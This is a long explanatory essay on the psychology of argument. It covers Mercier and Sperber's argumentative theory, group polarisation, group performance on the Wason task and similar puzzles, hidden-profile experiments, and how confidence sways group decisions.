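More than half the participants in the last four rows rejected an argument they had written minutes earlier, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. They had shown no such discernment when writing the arguments. In the second experiment, these participants abandoned 24% of their correct intuitive answers to the switched problem while justifying them, and 20% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

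A weakness of the design is that the researchers excluded the participants who noticed the switch, about half of the total. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not. According to *Discover* magazine's report on the study, the remaining participants may simply have paid less attention to the problems and to their own answers.

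Part of the rise in accuracy from 41% to 62% may come from the shorter list of answers. Participants first chose among five answers, but after the switch they were in effect choosing between two, one of which was always right. Random guessing would then have been right 50% of the time, a baseline missing from the headline numbers. Participants also had no real commitment to the answers they were defending, which they held only because a screen told them they did.

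### Groups that already agree

If people mostly collect arguments for their own side, members of a like-minded group will all collect arguments for the same side and nobody will test them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect discussion to make such groups more extreme and more confident, a pattern known as *group polarisation*.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used this pattern to argue that people overrate deliberation. In *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (2012), Landemore and Mercier summarise the cases Sunstein relies on. After discussion, moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist, and French citizens become more critical of American intentions in giving economic aid. Sunstein offers two explanations. Group members want the others to think well of them, so they move towards the group's apparent norm. They also hear a limited pool of arguments, most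 of which favour the same side.

Suppose four committee members favour a new road. Each knows two arguments for it that the others have not thought of, and all four know the same argument against it. After they share these at a meeting, each knows eight arguments for the road and still only one against. Their greater confidence would be reasonable if those nine arguments were a fair sample of all the relevant ones, but the members wanted the road, and that influenced which arguments they looked for.

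A person's opinions can also become more extreme when they think alone. Sadler and Tesser (1973) played people a recording of somebody who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Those who then had to think about the speaker gave more extreme opinions, in both directions, than those the researchers distracted. Social pressure cannot explain that result, though it may still add to polarisation in groups. Mercier and Sperber report that discussion often brings group members closer together when they disagree at the start.

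Sunstein suggests that groups might do better to skip discussion and take the middle opinion. Landemore and Mercier reply that his evidence concerns people who agree and never exchange opposing arguments, which they do not count as deliberation. They argue that a group needs members whose biases favor different conclusions, because each will then look for what the others overlook. Giving everyone full information would not be enough if they all wanted to reach the same conclusion.

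This reply depends partly on how deliberation is defined. If it means genuinely weighing both sides, a discussion that polarises its members will rarely qualify, but Sunstein's worry about real meetings remains. Landemore and Mercier note that Sunstein had anticipated the point by arguing that even like-minded people bring somewhat different views. His examples show that opinions moved, but not that they moved away from the truth. A group that is right to begin with may become both more extreme and more accurate.

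People who agree on a goal can still argue usefully about how to reach it. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), Mercier and Sperber discuss twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. All twelve opposed slavery, but their meetings led them to pursue the achievable aim of ending the slave trade instead of demanding immediate emancipation. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the Quakers disagreed about tactics, and so still had something to settle by arguing. One historical case cannot confirm this, but it is a reason to ask what a group's members disagree about, as well as whether they disagree.

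### Whether anyone can test the evolutionary story

The biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011) objects that specific claims about the evolution of behaviour are almost impossible to test, because fossils reveal little about behaviour, humans have few close relatives for comparison, and people no longer live in the conditions in which they evolved. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, but they reply that a trait's function leaves traces in how it works today. For example, the structure of the human foot shows that it is better adapted to walking than to running.

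Other critics doubt that the bias would have been useful. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, asks what a speaker gains by making others believe what she already believes. If she and her listener have the same evidence, she is as likely as he is to have misjudged it. If she knows that she has better evidence, she can share it and has no need for bias. If she doesn't know whose evidence is better, pushing her own view will spread errors as well as truths.

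Mercier replied to a draft of the paper that each person can start by assuming she is right and let the listeners work out who is. In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, he and Sperber describe two engineers, one favouring a suspension bridge and the other a cantilever. If each builds the case for one design, they can cover all the arguments with half the work. Dogramaci accepts that this may hold for bridges, but doubts that the reasons behind everyday choices are hard enough to find for dividing the search to explain why the bias evolved.

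Other researchers have proposed rival explanations. *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* (Michel and Peters, 2020) argues that confirmation bias also occurs outside reasoning, where the need to persuade could not explain it. In computer simulations, Rollwage and Fleming (2021) found that the bias can help individuals who are good at sensing when they are wrong, because they can discount contradictory evidence when they are right and seek new information when they are not. *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011) allows that reasoning may have begun as argument but says it later took on a role in individual thought.

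One can ask whether the winning side in an argument is likely to be right without settling any of this. The prediction about groups needs people today to be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, however they acquired that habit.

### From puzzles to contested questions

Much of the evidence that people evaluate arguments well comes from problems with a provable answer, such as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. Listeners cannot check an argument about whether to build a road in the same way.

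Mercier and Sperber cite research on persuasion as well as on puzzles. Petty and Cacioppo (1979) gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam. The strong ones included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam, and the weak ones included a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to suffer it too. Students whom the exam would affect responded much more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones.

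Researchers in this field, however, choose their "strong" arguments partly by checking beforehand that people find them convincing, so some commentators said it was no surprise that these arguments convinced people. Mercier and Sperber answer that one of the strong arguments, that graduates of schools with the exam earn higher starting salaries, does support the exam better than an appeal to tradition. That seems right, but the result shows only that students can tell relevant evidence from irrelevant remarks. Competent advocates on both sides of a real dispute will offer relevant evidence, and the experiment did not test whether the exam was a good idea.

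A correct argument can fail to persuade people even on a simple problem. In one example, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $10 on each sale, or $20 in all, but many people subtract $10 because he paid more to get the horse back. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake stuck with it after seeing the correct calculation, unless the explanation also addressed what had misled them. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants did not discuss the problem in a group, and that in an earlier study people did switch when someone in their group presented the right answer. In a live discussion, an opponent can at least find out where the misunderstanding lies, which is not possible with a written argument.

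Good evaluation may also lead to a false conclusion when the available evidence favors the wrong side. Mercier and Sperber give the example of early twentieth-century geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move. They attribute the geologists' mistake to the state of knowledge at the time, not to poor reasoning.

### Whether listeners screen for agreement

People may approve of arguments because they like the conclusions, which challenges the premise about listeners more directly. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a study of how people detect fallacies, lists several experiments in which participants rated everyday arguments higher when they agreed with the claim.

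In the best-known experiment of this type, Charles Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Each side judged the study that contradicted its view to be much worse. In later work on political arguments, the effect was clearest among the most knowledgeable people, who can think of more objections.

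Some of what looks like screening may be reasonable. Suppose two listeners agree that an argument is four times as likely to turn up when its conclusion is true as when it is false. The first listener started out 50% sure of the conclusion and should now be 80% sure, while the second started at 5% and should now be about 17% sure. Only the first should accept the conclusion, even though both judged the argument equally strong. Mercier likewise says that people may reject a conclusion because it was implausible to begin with and still recognise the argument's strength.

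That defence doesn't cover the death-penalty experiment, in which participants rated the quality of the studies themselves. Mercier and Sperber say that these participants were producing arguments, since they already had an opinion and were looking for ways to defend it. They may be right about what the participants were doing, but a juror who makes up her mind before hearing both sides is in the same position, and her verdict is no more accurate if her fault-finding counts as producing arguments rather than evaluating them.

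Mercier and Sperber also report an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source made no apparent difference to their judgments of the arguments, though Mercier and Sperber call this result preliminary. It suggests that people can judge an argument independently of its source, but doesn't show whether they can set aside their existing beliefs.

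Disagreement can make people more careful. In a 1983 study of belief bias, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion seemed unbelievable. So scepticism can improve a listener's judgement, provided she is still willing to accept a good argument. Participants in the selective-laziness study had little reason to resist one, but someone who has spent years defending a position has more to lose by changing her mind.

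Audiences face a further difficulty because they cannot answer back. Mercier expects an inconclusive argument against a firmly held opinion to have no effect, or even to backfire, if the listener thinks of objections that the speaker never gets to address. In a conversation the listener can raise those objections, but a speaker at a public debate has to guess what each member of the audience is thinking.

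### Whether any result could count against the theory

The argumentative theory predicts bias in speakers and objectivity in listeners, so it can fit many findings if researchers decide afterwards which role a participant was playing. The reinterpretation of the death-penalty study is one example. Another is the reinterpretation of an experiment in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They usually test sequences that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and psychologists have long treated this as confirmation bias. Mercier and Sperber instead classify it as a sensible search that involves no reasoning, like looking for your keys where you remember leaving them.

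In their article, Mercier and Sperber also predict that genuine confirmation bias "should occur only in argumentative situations". This is hard to reconcile with their statement a page later that finding the bias only in argumentative settings would be evidence against the theory. The two statements are compatible if people who reason alone are preparing for future arguments, as Mercier and Sperber believe they often are, but then almost any reasoning can count as argumentative.

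Some of the theory's predictions could have failed. In the selective-laziness experiments, participants could have accepted their own arguments even when these were presented as someone else's, or rejected good and bad ones equally often. Mercier and Sperber say that finding cultures whose members were unwilling to argue or unable to reason would be a "deadly blow" to the theory, though they admit that there is little data from outside Western countries.

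In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) predicts that groups will do better than people working alone when their members have common incentives, disagree about something, and exchange arguments in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way. Evidence for this prediction is hardest to explain away when the task has a provable answer, because researchers can then measure success without deciding who produced arguments and who evaluated them. In one experiment with the Wason task, about 80% of answers from groups were correct, compared with the roughly 10% typical of individuals.

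## Problem-solving groups whose answers can be checked

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil ran the best-known experiment on groups solving the Wason task, which asks which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4 instead of E and 7. Someone who sees the mistake can show the others that turning over 4 is useless, because neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it would break the rule.

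Between 10% and 20% of students solved the task alone, while 70% to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups. Copying a member who already had the answer probably explains only part of this gain. A group of six would include at least one solver 47% of the time if each student had a 10% chance of solving the task, and 74% of the time if each had a 20% chance. Some of Moshman and Geil's groups reached the right answer even though no member had chosen it beforehand. One member may notice that the 4 card proves nothing, and another that the 7 card could break the rule. The philosopher Neil Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, describes this as combining several members' insights while rejecting their false ideas.

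Other researchers have found smaller but still large gains. Mercier and colleagues reported a rise from 20% to 63% in Japan. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu found 9% correct among individuals and 50% in groups. They also replaced discussion with competitive auctions, which gave participants conflicting interests, and people learned as much as in ordinary groups. A shared goal may therefore matter less when an answer can be checked, although bidders competing for profit are not trying to persuade a judge, as advocates are.

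Levy describes a study in which managers, students and specialists in the psychology of reasoning all greatly underestimated how much discussion would help people solve the Wason task.

### What one printed argument can do

A group member with the right answer might persuade the others with a good argument, or just by sounding sure of herself. Trouche and colleagues separated these possibilities by having people read arguments instead of hearing them from a speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. After answering, each student read a printed explanation that an earlier participant had given. The researchers chose explanations of similar length for the right answer and for the tempting wrong one, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

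Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

The researchers then gave the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick to 215 people online. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right answer after reading one argument for it, and 62 of those 65 could then justify it correctly. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle changed their minds.

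People might have responded to the wording of the argument without following its logic. To check this, Trouche and colleagues showed other participants the same arguments with the variant of the puzzle that asks whether a married person is looking at another married person. Going through both cases no longer leads to "yes", because if Linda is unmarried, nobody is looking at a married person. Only one of the 26 people who had correctly answered "cannot be determined" changed her mind.

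When the researchers drew five arguments for the right answer at random from those participants had written, 41 of 83 people (49%) switched, so the argument used earlier was not unusually good. The least effective of the five persuaded 33% of its readers and the most effective 63%.

Confidence in a wrong answer did not make people less likely to give it up. Among people with the usual wrong answer to the original puzzle, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought highly of their *reasons* were more likely to switch than those who did not. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the right argument was simple enough to give readers a sudden insight before they started looking for objections.

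These experiments are strong evidence that people can recognise a sound argument against their own answer, but they did not compare right and wrong arguments on equal terms. People who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered and rejected the tempting answer, so the argument for it told them nothing new, whereas people who were wrong were seeing the case-by-case argument for the first time. A judge who hears both arguments before working on the question is in a different position from either group. More than half of those who were wrong about the Linda problem kept their answer even when given a valid argument against it.

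### What discussion adds

Trouche and colleagues also had 98 students in Switzerland answer the original puzzle alone and then discuss it in groups of three to five until they agreed.

Of the 87 students in the analysis, 19 (22%) solved the puzzle alone, and 55 (63%) gave the right answer after discussion. All eleven groups that started with at least one correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one person persuaded the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer after every member had started with "cannot be determined".

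The record of eleven out of eleven depends on which groups count. The researchers left out three of the original 25. Two of these included someone who had answered "yes" without a sound reason. The third had objected that widowers are neither married nor unmarried. One of its members had solved the puzzle alone, so if that group counts as a failure, the record is eleven out of twelve.

Because the groups had to agree, some students may have gone along with an answer they did not understand. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave each student two new puzzles to solve alone. One used the same logic in a building where some residents had dogs. The other looked similar, but "cannot be determined" was correct, so students who had just learned to say "yes" would get it wrong.

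Thirty-four students (39%) solved both puzzles, and 31 of them came from groups that had found the right answer. Those groups contained 55 students, of whom 19 had solved the original puzzle before any discussion. Even if all 19 were among those 31, at least 12 of the 36 who had changed their minds must have understood the argument well enough to reuse it. The number could be as high as 31.

In four of the eleven groups, the most confident member did not have the right answer, but the group still chose it. Other researchers have found groups that adopted a confident member's wrong answer. It is less certain how correct members persuade the rest. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers have directly observed group discussions, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions.

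### A right answer that is hard to defend

Trouche and colleagues repeated the group experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds and three arithmetic problems. In one, three birds take 30 minutes to circle a mountain, and the children must say how long four birds will take (30 minutes). In another, Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right, and they must work out how many books she has (76). The third is the horse-trading puzzle with a stamp instead of a horse. Half the groups started with an equivalent version of each problem.

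| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a correct member that gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda and Patrick (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| Birds (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Bookshelf (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

More children solved the stamp problem alone than solved either of the other two problems, but those who solved it were less successful at persuading their groups. In four groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than the children who disagreed with them, and only one of these groups reached the right answer.

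The researchers suggest that these children could do the sum but could not explain why buying the stamp back at a higher price is not a loss. In an earlier study, 46% of undergraduates made this mistake, compared with 12% when the problem involved two different objects.

Children learned from discussion when it brought out the right answer. Those whose group included someone with the right answer later solved a similar problem alone 44% to 63% of the time, depending on the problem. Children who had heard the experimenter explain the answer did so 55% to 57% of the time, and the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

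### How many correct members a group needs

Laughlin found that an answer needs more supporters as it becomes harder to demonstrate, rising to about two-thirds of the group when nobody can demonstrate it. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, gives two correct members as the usual requirement for tasks with a right answer, and treats "truth wins" as an exception for puzzles that depend on sudden insight.

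The requirement matters a great deal. Suppose five people first answer a question independently, and the group gives the right answer only if enough of them are right. The table shows how often the group succeeds if it needs one, two or three correct members. (For five people, three is a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would require four and make success rarer still.)

| Chance that each member is right | One is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed |
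|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

In the middle row, the members' knowledge is the same in every column, but the group is right 92% of the time if it recognises a correct answer and 32% of the time if it follows the majority. In the second case, it would do better to adopt the answer of one member picked at random.

Some parts of a task can be easier to check than others. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required them to discover a rule. The groups proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, and they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already disproved. This fits the fact that players in Laughlin's card game can disprove a rule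 but cannot prove one.

On some problems, groups do better than any of their members would have done alone. In a 2006 study by Laughlin and co-workers, groups of three, four and five outperformed the best of an equal number of individuals at breaking a code in which each letter stood for a number. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three, according to the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist. Adding members helps little once a group has enough people to find and check the solution.

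The difficulty of finding an answer is a poor guide to how many supporters it needs, because outsiders can recognise good answers to some hard problems but not others. In Marcoci and colleagues' collection of written explanations, teams asked to identify the source of a document scored only 17% on average, but untrained raters preferred the more accurate team's explanation 74% of the time. Teams scored 7% on a simple probability problem, and there the raters did hardly better than chance.

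### Problems closer to public questions

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, but Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, used a problem about climate change. They asked 141 people at an Australian university which of four graphs of future carbon dioxide emissions would stop the amount in the atmosphere from rising. The amount stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate at which oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide, but many people choose a graph in which emissions stop growing but do not fall.

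Groups of four went from 41% correct to 75% after ten minutes of online chat. Pairs went from 53% to 65%, a rise that could be due to chance. People who were given the ten minutes to reflect alone stayed at 38%, but 80% of them typed nothing, so the difference may partly reflect who thought about the problem again and who did not.

In 15 of the 20 groups of four, at least one member had chosen the right graph at the start. Thirteen of those 15 groups gave the right answer in the end, as did two of the five groups without such a member. This is close to a "truth wins" pattern on a question with political overtones.

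At least 11 of the 60 people whose groups gave the right answer had accepted it without being convinced. When the researchers asked all 80 group members individually what they would have chosen, 49 picked the right graph.

Massolo and Traversi (2025) found a much weaker pattern in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, which asked Argentine students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. For example, someone might be told that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, and conclude that some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is believable, but it doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.

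On everyday factual content, accuracy rose from 71% for individuals to 78% for groups. Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" (a group answers correctly if any member does) describes these groups best, because it correctly predicted 78.6% of their answers. But there were only two possible answers, so nearly every group had at least one correct member and the rule nearly always predicted success. Its accuracy was therefore bound to be close to the groups' own success rate.

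Cases where only one member had been right are a better test. In those cases, the group gave the right answer 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of these failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, where the majority shared the same mistaken intuition. All the improvement came on valid arguments, while accuracy on invalid ones fell slightly. Groups that had only become more willing to call an argument valid would show the same pattern.

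The researchers repeated the study with arguments about abortion. Groups again did better than individuals, 77% to 67%, but majority rule described their decisions better than "truth wins". Massolo and Traversi suggest that students may have argued for their side of the abortion issue instead of discussing the logic. That is possible, but a lone correct member did no worse than in the factual study, prevailing in 7 of 17 cases. The sample is also poorly suited to testing this explanation, because 92% of the students were on the same side and about two-thirds of the groups had no member on the other side.

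### Facts that only one member knows

All these groups had the relevant facts in front of them. On a real committee, members often know different things, and discussion works only if they share what they know.

Suppose a committee of three must choose between plans A and B. Seven equally important facts favour A and four favour B. All three members know the four facts favouring B and one of the facts favouring A. Each member also knows two facts favouring A that the others do not. Each therefore counts three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they shared everything they know, they would count seven for A and four for B, and prefer A. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because no member can identify the better option alone.

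Stasser and Titus (1985) gave this example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* and tested the idea with groups of four students choosing a student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad ones. In one condition, every student read everything. In another, each student read only two of A's good qualities but all four bad ones, and all four of B's good qualities but only one bad one. Each group still had all the information between them.

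The groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the start, not the one with the best overall record. Memory tests showed that discussion had mostly preserved the students' distorted impressions of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. First, a fact that several people know is more likely to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which here was the wrong candidate.

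In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups also made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same in groups of three deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members spent more time discussing the facts they all knew, but only their discussion of facts known to a single member affected how well they decided.

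People who already prefer one candidate tend to give less weight to new facts that favour another. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would miss the better option for this reason even if their members exchanged all their information perfectly.

Groups are more likely to solve a problem when they expect it to have a provable answer. In an experiment reported in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups, with the critical clues divided among them. The mystery was equally solvable for all the groups, but 67% of those that believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer did so, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they could only make a judgment. The groups that expected to solve the case also spent more of their discussion on the critical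 clues.

"Best" has a limited meaning in many of these experiments. Stasser and Titus say that in their own study the best candidate is the one that most of the information available to the group favours, and that nobody can prove he would make a good president. The failure is still relevant to rival advocates. As Milgrom and Roberts's model predicts, an advocate for candidate A would have looked for A's good points and presented them all, but could not have presented any that only a silent committee member knew.

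### Discussing whether a news story is true

A group may also face a question whose correct answer its members cannot determine from the information they have. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) had 111 university students rate four news stories on a six-point scale from "most likely false" to "most likely true". Two were false, including one claiming that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer.

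The students then reconsidered all four stories. In groups of three, they discussed one false story and one true one for up to six minutes each. For the other two, each student wrote down reasons for and against believing them. This control separates the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again.

Students' average accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 out of 6 when they discussed the stories, and from 3.88 to 4.08 when they wrote about them alone, though the second rise could be chance. The extra gain from discussion was about a third of a point, a small effect (partial eta squared = 0.035) that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). In four groups, all three members initially believed the false story they discussed, and 5 of those 12 people rated it false afterwards. Polarisation alone would have strengthened their initial belief, but this is a very small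 number of people.

Carbone and colleagues found no such gain on the true stories, where average accuracy fell from 3.30 to 3.15, a change that could be due to chance. They argue that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while showing that it is true takes factual evidence. But the students may instead have become more suspicious of everything they read. Across all four stories, accuracy did not reliably improve.

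The researchers reply that students who had discussed a false story also did better on the next one, which they considered alone. But general suspicion could also explain this, since it could carry over to the next story just as an insight could. With only two true stories, the results also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. One was an Italian newspaper's report that repeatedly using surgical masks does more harm than wearing none, so students who had sensible doubts about the claim were scored as less accurate.

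## Experiments on confidence and status in groups

The students who discussed news stories could not look anything up, so each had to decide how far to trust the other two. People in that position often rely on how confident a speaker sounds or on the speaker's status, and either can be a sensible guide.

### When it makes sense to follow confidence

The confidence heuristic is reasonable only if people generally sound surer when they know more, and the speaker and listener want the same outcome. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one of them, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds sure, Ben should probably go along with her, even if she never explains why. A used-car dealer probably knows more about a car than the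 customer does, but his confidence that it will last another five years should not persuade her, because he wants to sell it.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on 56 students, who worked in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photographs and earned money according to both partners' choices. One partner had a composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. They could talk but not see each other's pictures. It is hard to explain why two faces look alike, so the better-informed partner had few arguments to offer.

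In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a good likeness picked the suspect 73% of the time and were 71% confident on average when they did. People with a poor likeness picked the suspect 7% of the time and were 38% confident in the wrong faces they chose. Confidence was therefore a good sign of who had the better evidence. In the main experiment, partners with the good likeness were more confident and more persuasive, as the heuristic predicts.

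The effect was larger when the researchers replaced the faces with geometric shapes. It was similar whether pairs talked face to face or by instant message, although the researchers had expected pairs to do better face to face because typing leaves out tone of voice and facial expression. Partners with strong evidence tended to suggest an answer first, and going first may have helped persuade the other.

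### Advisers who sound too sure

Nobody in those pairs had a reason to overstate their confidence. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident.

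Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes experiments in which students judged financial advisers. The advisers assessed 24 stocks and were right about the same number, but two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct predictions they believed he had made.

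Believing an overconfident adviser can lose a client money. Suppose two advisers are both right about three stocks in four, but one says he is 75% sure each time and the other says 95%. A client who believes the second adviser would think it fair to stake $19 to win $1 on each of his predictions. She would win three bets in four but lose an average of $4 per bet.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though this difference disappears when there are signs that the outcome is fairly certain. Advisers also seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. This is a sensible cue, since an adviser who is 95% sure of everything gives clients no idea which predictions to rely on. However, Price and Stone's third experiment suggested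 that students who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thinking may not be the same as stopping to reflect, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

### Questions that mislead most people

Confidence can also mislead when everyone is honest and wants the right answer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argues that people answer questions such as "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?" from a few clues that come to mind, and feel sure when the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same clues, so their confidence depends on which answer most of those clues favour, whether or not it is correct.

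Suppose 70% of the clues that might occur to people favour Sydney, and each person thinks of three and goes with the majority. About 78% of people will choose Sydney and 22% will choose Canberra. All three clues will agree for 44% of those who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who choose Canberra, so the people who are wrong will tend to be more confident. If 70% of the clues favoured the right answer, as they might for Oslo over Copenhagen, the people who are right would tend to be more confident.

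Koriat had people answer alone, then paired them up without their ever meeting and took the answer of whichever partner was more confident, after adjusting for the fact that some people are always surer than others. On a task that involved spotting an odd item in a brief display, the answers chosen this way for 19 pairs were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner in each pair. Bahrami and colleagues had found a similar advantage in 2010 among pairs who talked freely and had similar eyesight. When partners differed widely in ability, the pair did worse than its better partner alone.

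Koriat then used comparisons of lines and shapes, many of which most people get wrong, such as which of two irregular lines is longer. The table shows the results for 39 pairs.

| | Better partner | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons most people get right | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| Comparisons most people get wrong | 27% | 20% | 32% |

On the misleading comparisons, following the less confident partner would have worked best, but only someone who knows that a question is misleading can use that strategy. The Psychologist reports that Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, asked whether there was any way to tell in advance that a question is misleading.

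*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) describes a method that may help. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will agree, and the group favours the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose people are asked to name the capital of Australia, and 70% say Sydney and expect 85% of everyone to say the same. The other 30% say Canberra but know that Sydney is a common mistake, so they expect 75% to say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is 82%, but only 70% choose it, so the method selects Canberra. It works in this example because the people who know the answer also know how others go wrong. Bang and Frith report that the method produces better decisions than a majority vote or weighting answers by confidence.

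Koriat's simulated pairs could not correct each other, so a real conversation might have exposed the mistake. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 80 students working in pairs. The students compared 16 pairs of lines, half of them misleading, first alone and then together until they agreed. Alone, they judged 82% of the ordinary line pairs correctly and 33% of the misleading ones, though their average confidence in the misleading ones was 72%.

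Discussion made the students more accurate on the ordinary lines and less accurate on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 57.7% to 57.2%. In a second experiment, another 40 pairs answered true-or-false questions about geography, such as whether Lima is west of Miami (it is not; most of South America lies further east than people imagine). The pattern was the same, and the small overall rise from 64.4% to 66.2% could be due to chance.

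When pairs agreed on a wrong answer about the misleading lines, discussion also raised their average confidence from 72% to 80%.

Confidence explains only part of this. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed 58% of the time on the lines and 65% on the geography questions, compared with 50% by chance. Koriat suggests that the arguments also pushed pairs towards the popular answer. For instance, one student argued that a line was longer because it had more segments. A shorter line can also have more segments, but a partner who couldn't measure the lines could not easily refute the argument.

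### Confidence on mathematics problems

In *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs a range of problems and found that confidence predicted influence more strongly on intellective tasks, such as mathematics, than on judgmental ones. This may be surprising, since people can check each other's work in mathematics.

Trouche and colleagues report that, on easy mathematics problems, all 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong, 7 adopted the wrong answer.

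These figures are weaker evidence for the power of confidence than they first appear. If every pair had followed the more confident partner, 24 of the 36 would have been right. Five pairs rejected the more confident partner's wrong answer, so as many as 29 could have been right. The counts also don't show whether the less confident partner had the right answer in the seven pairs that went wrong. In any pair where both partners were wrong, the more confident one did not override a correct answer.

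Aramovich and Larson used similar problems with larger groups. According to Trouche and colleagues, members with correct answers tended to be more confident at the start, but during discussion, confidence affected which answers people preferred whether or not those answers were correct. One reason was that a member who alone had the right answer but was unsure of it often did not speak up, so the others never heard the answer.

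Aramovich and Larson found that group members who had the correct answer were more likely to demonstrate their solution when they were in the minority than in the majority, which makes sense because a majority has less need to explain itself. Demonstrations were also more common when the group's goal encouraged learning. A chair who asks everyone to understand the answer, not just agree on one, might therefore hear from people who would otherwise keep quiet.

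Iris Levin and Sara Druyan (1993) found that schoolchildren discussing certain science problems tended to believe the most confident child, right or wrong, and on one problem they did worse after talking. Trouche and colleagues reply that this problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had probably not learned. Two points on a spinning wheel complete each turn together, but the outer one travels further and so has a higher ordinary speed. A child could have had good reasons for the wrong answer, so the others may have been persuaded by those reasons rather than by the child's confidence.

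### When listeners see an adviser's mistakes

Overconfidence can reduce a person's credibility once others discover it. Elizabeth Tenney and co-workers (2007, 2008) asked people to evaluate fictional eyewitnesses. An error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness, but it did much less damage to that of an unsure witness, who had already expressed doubt.

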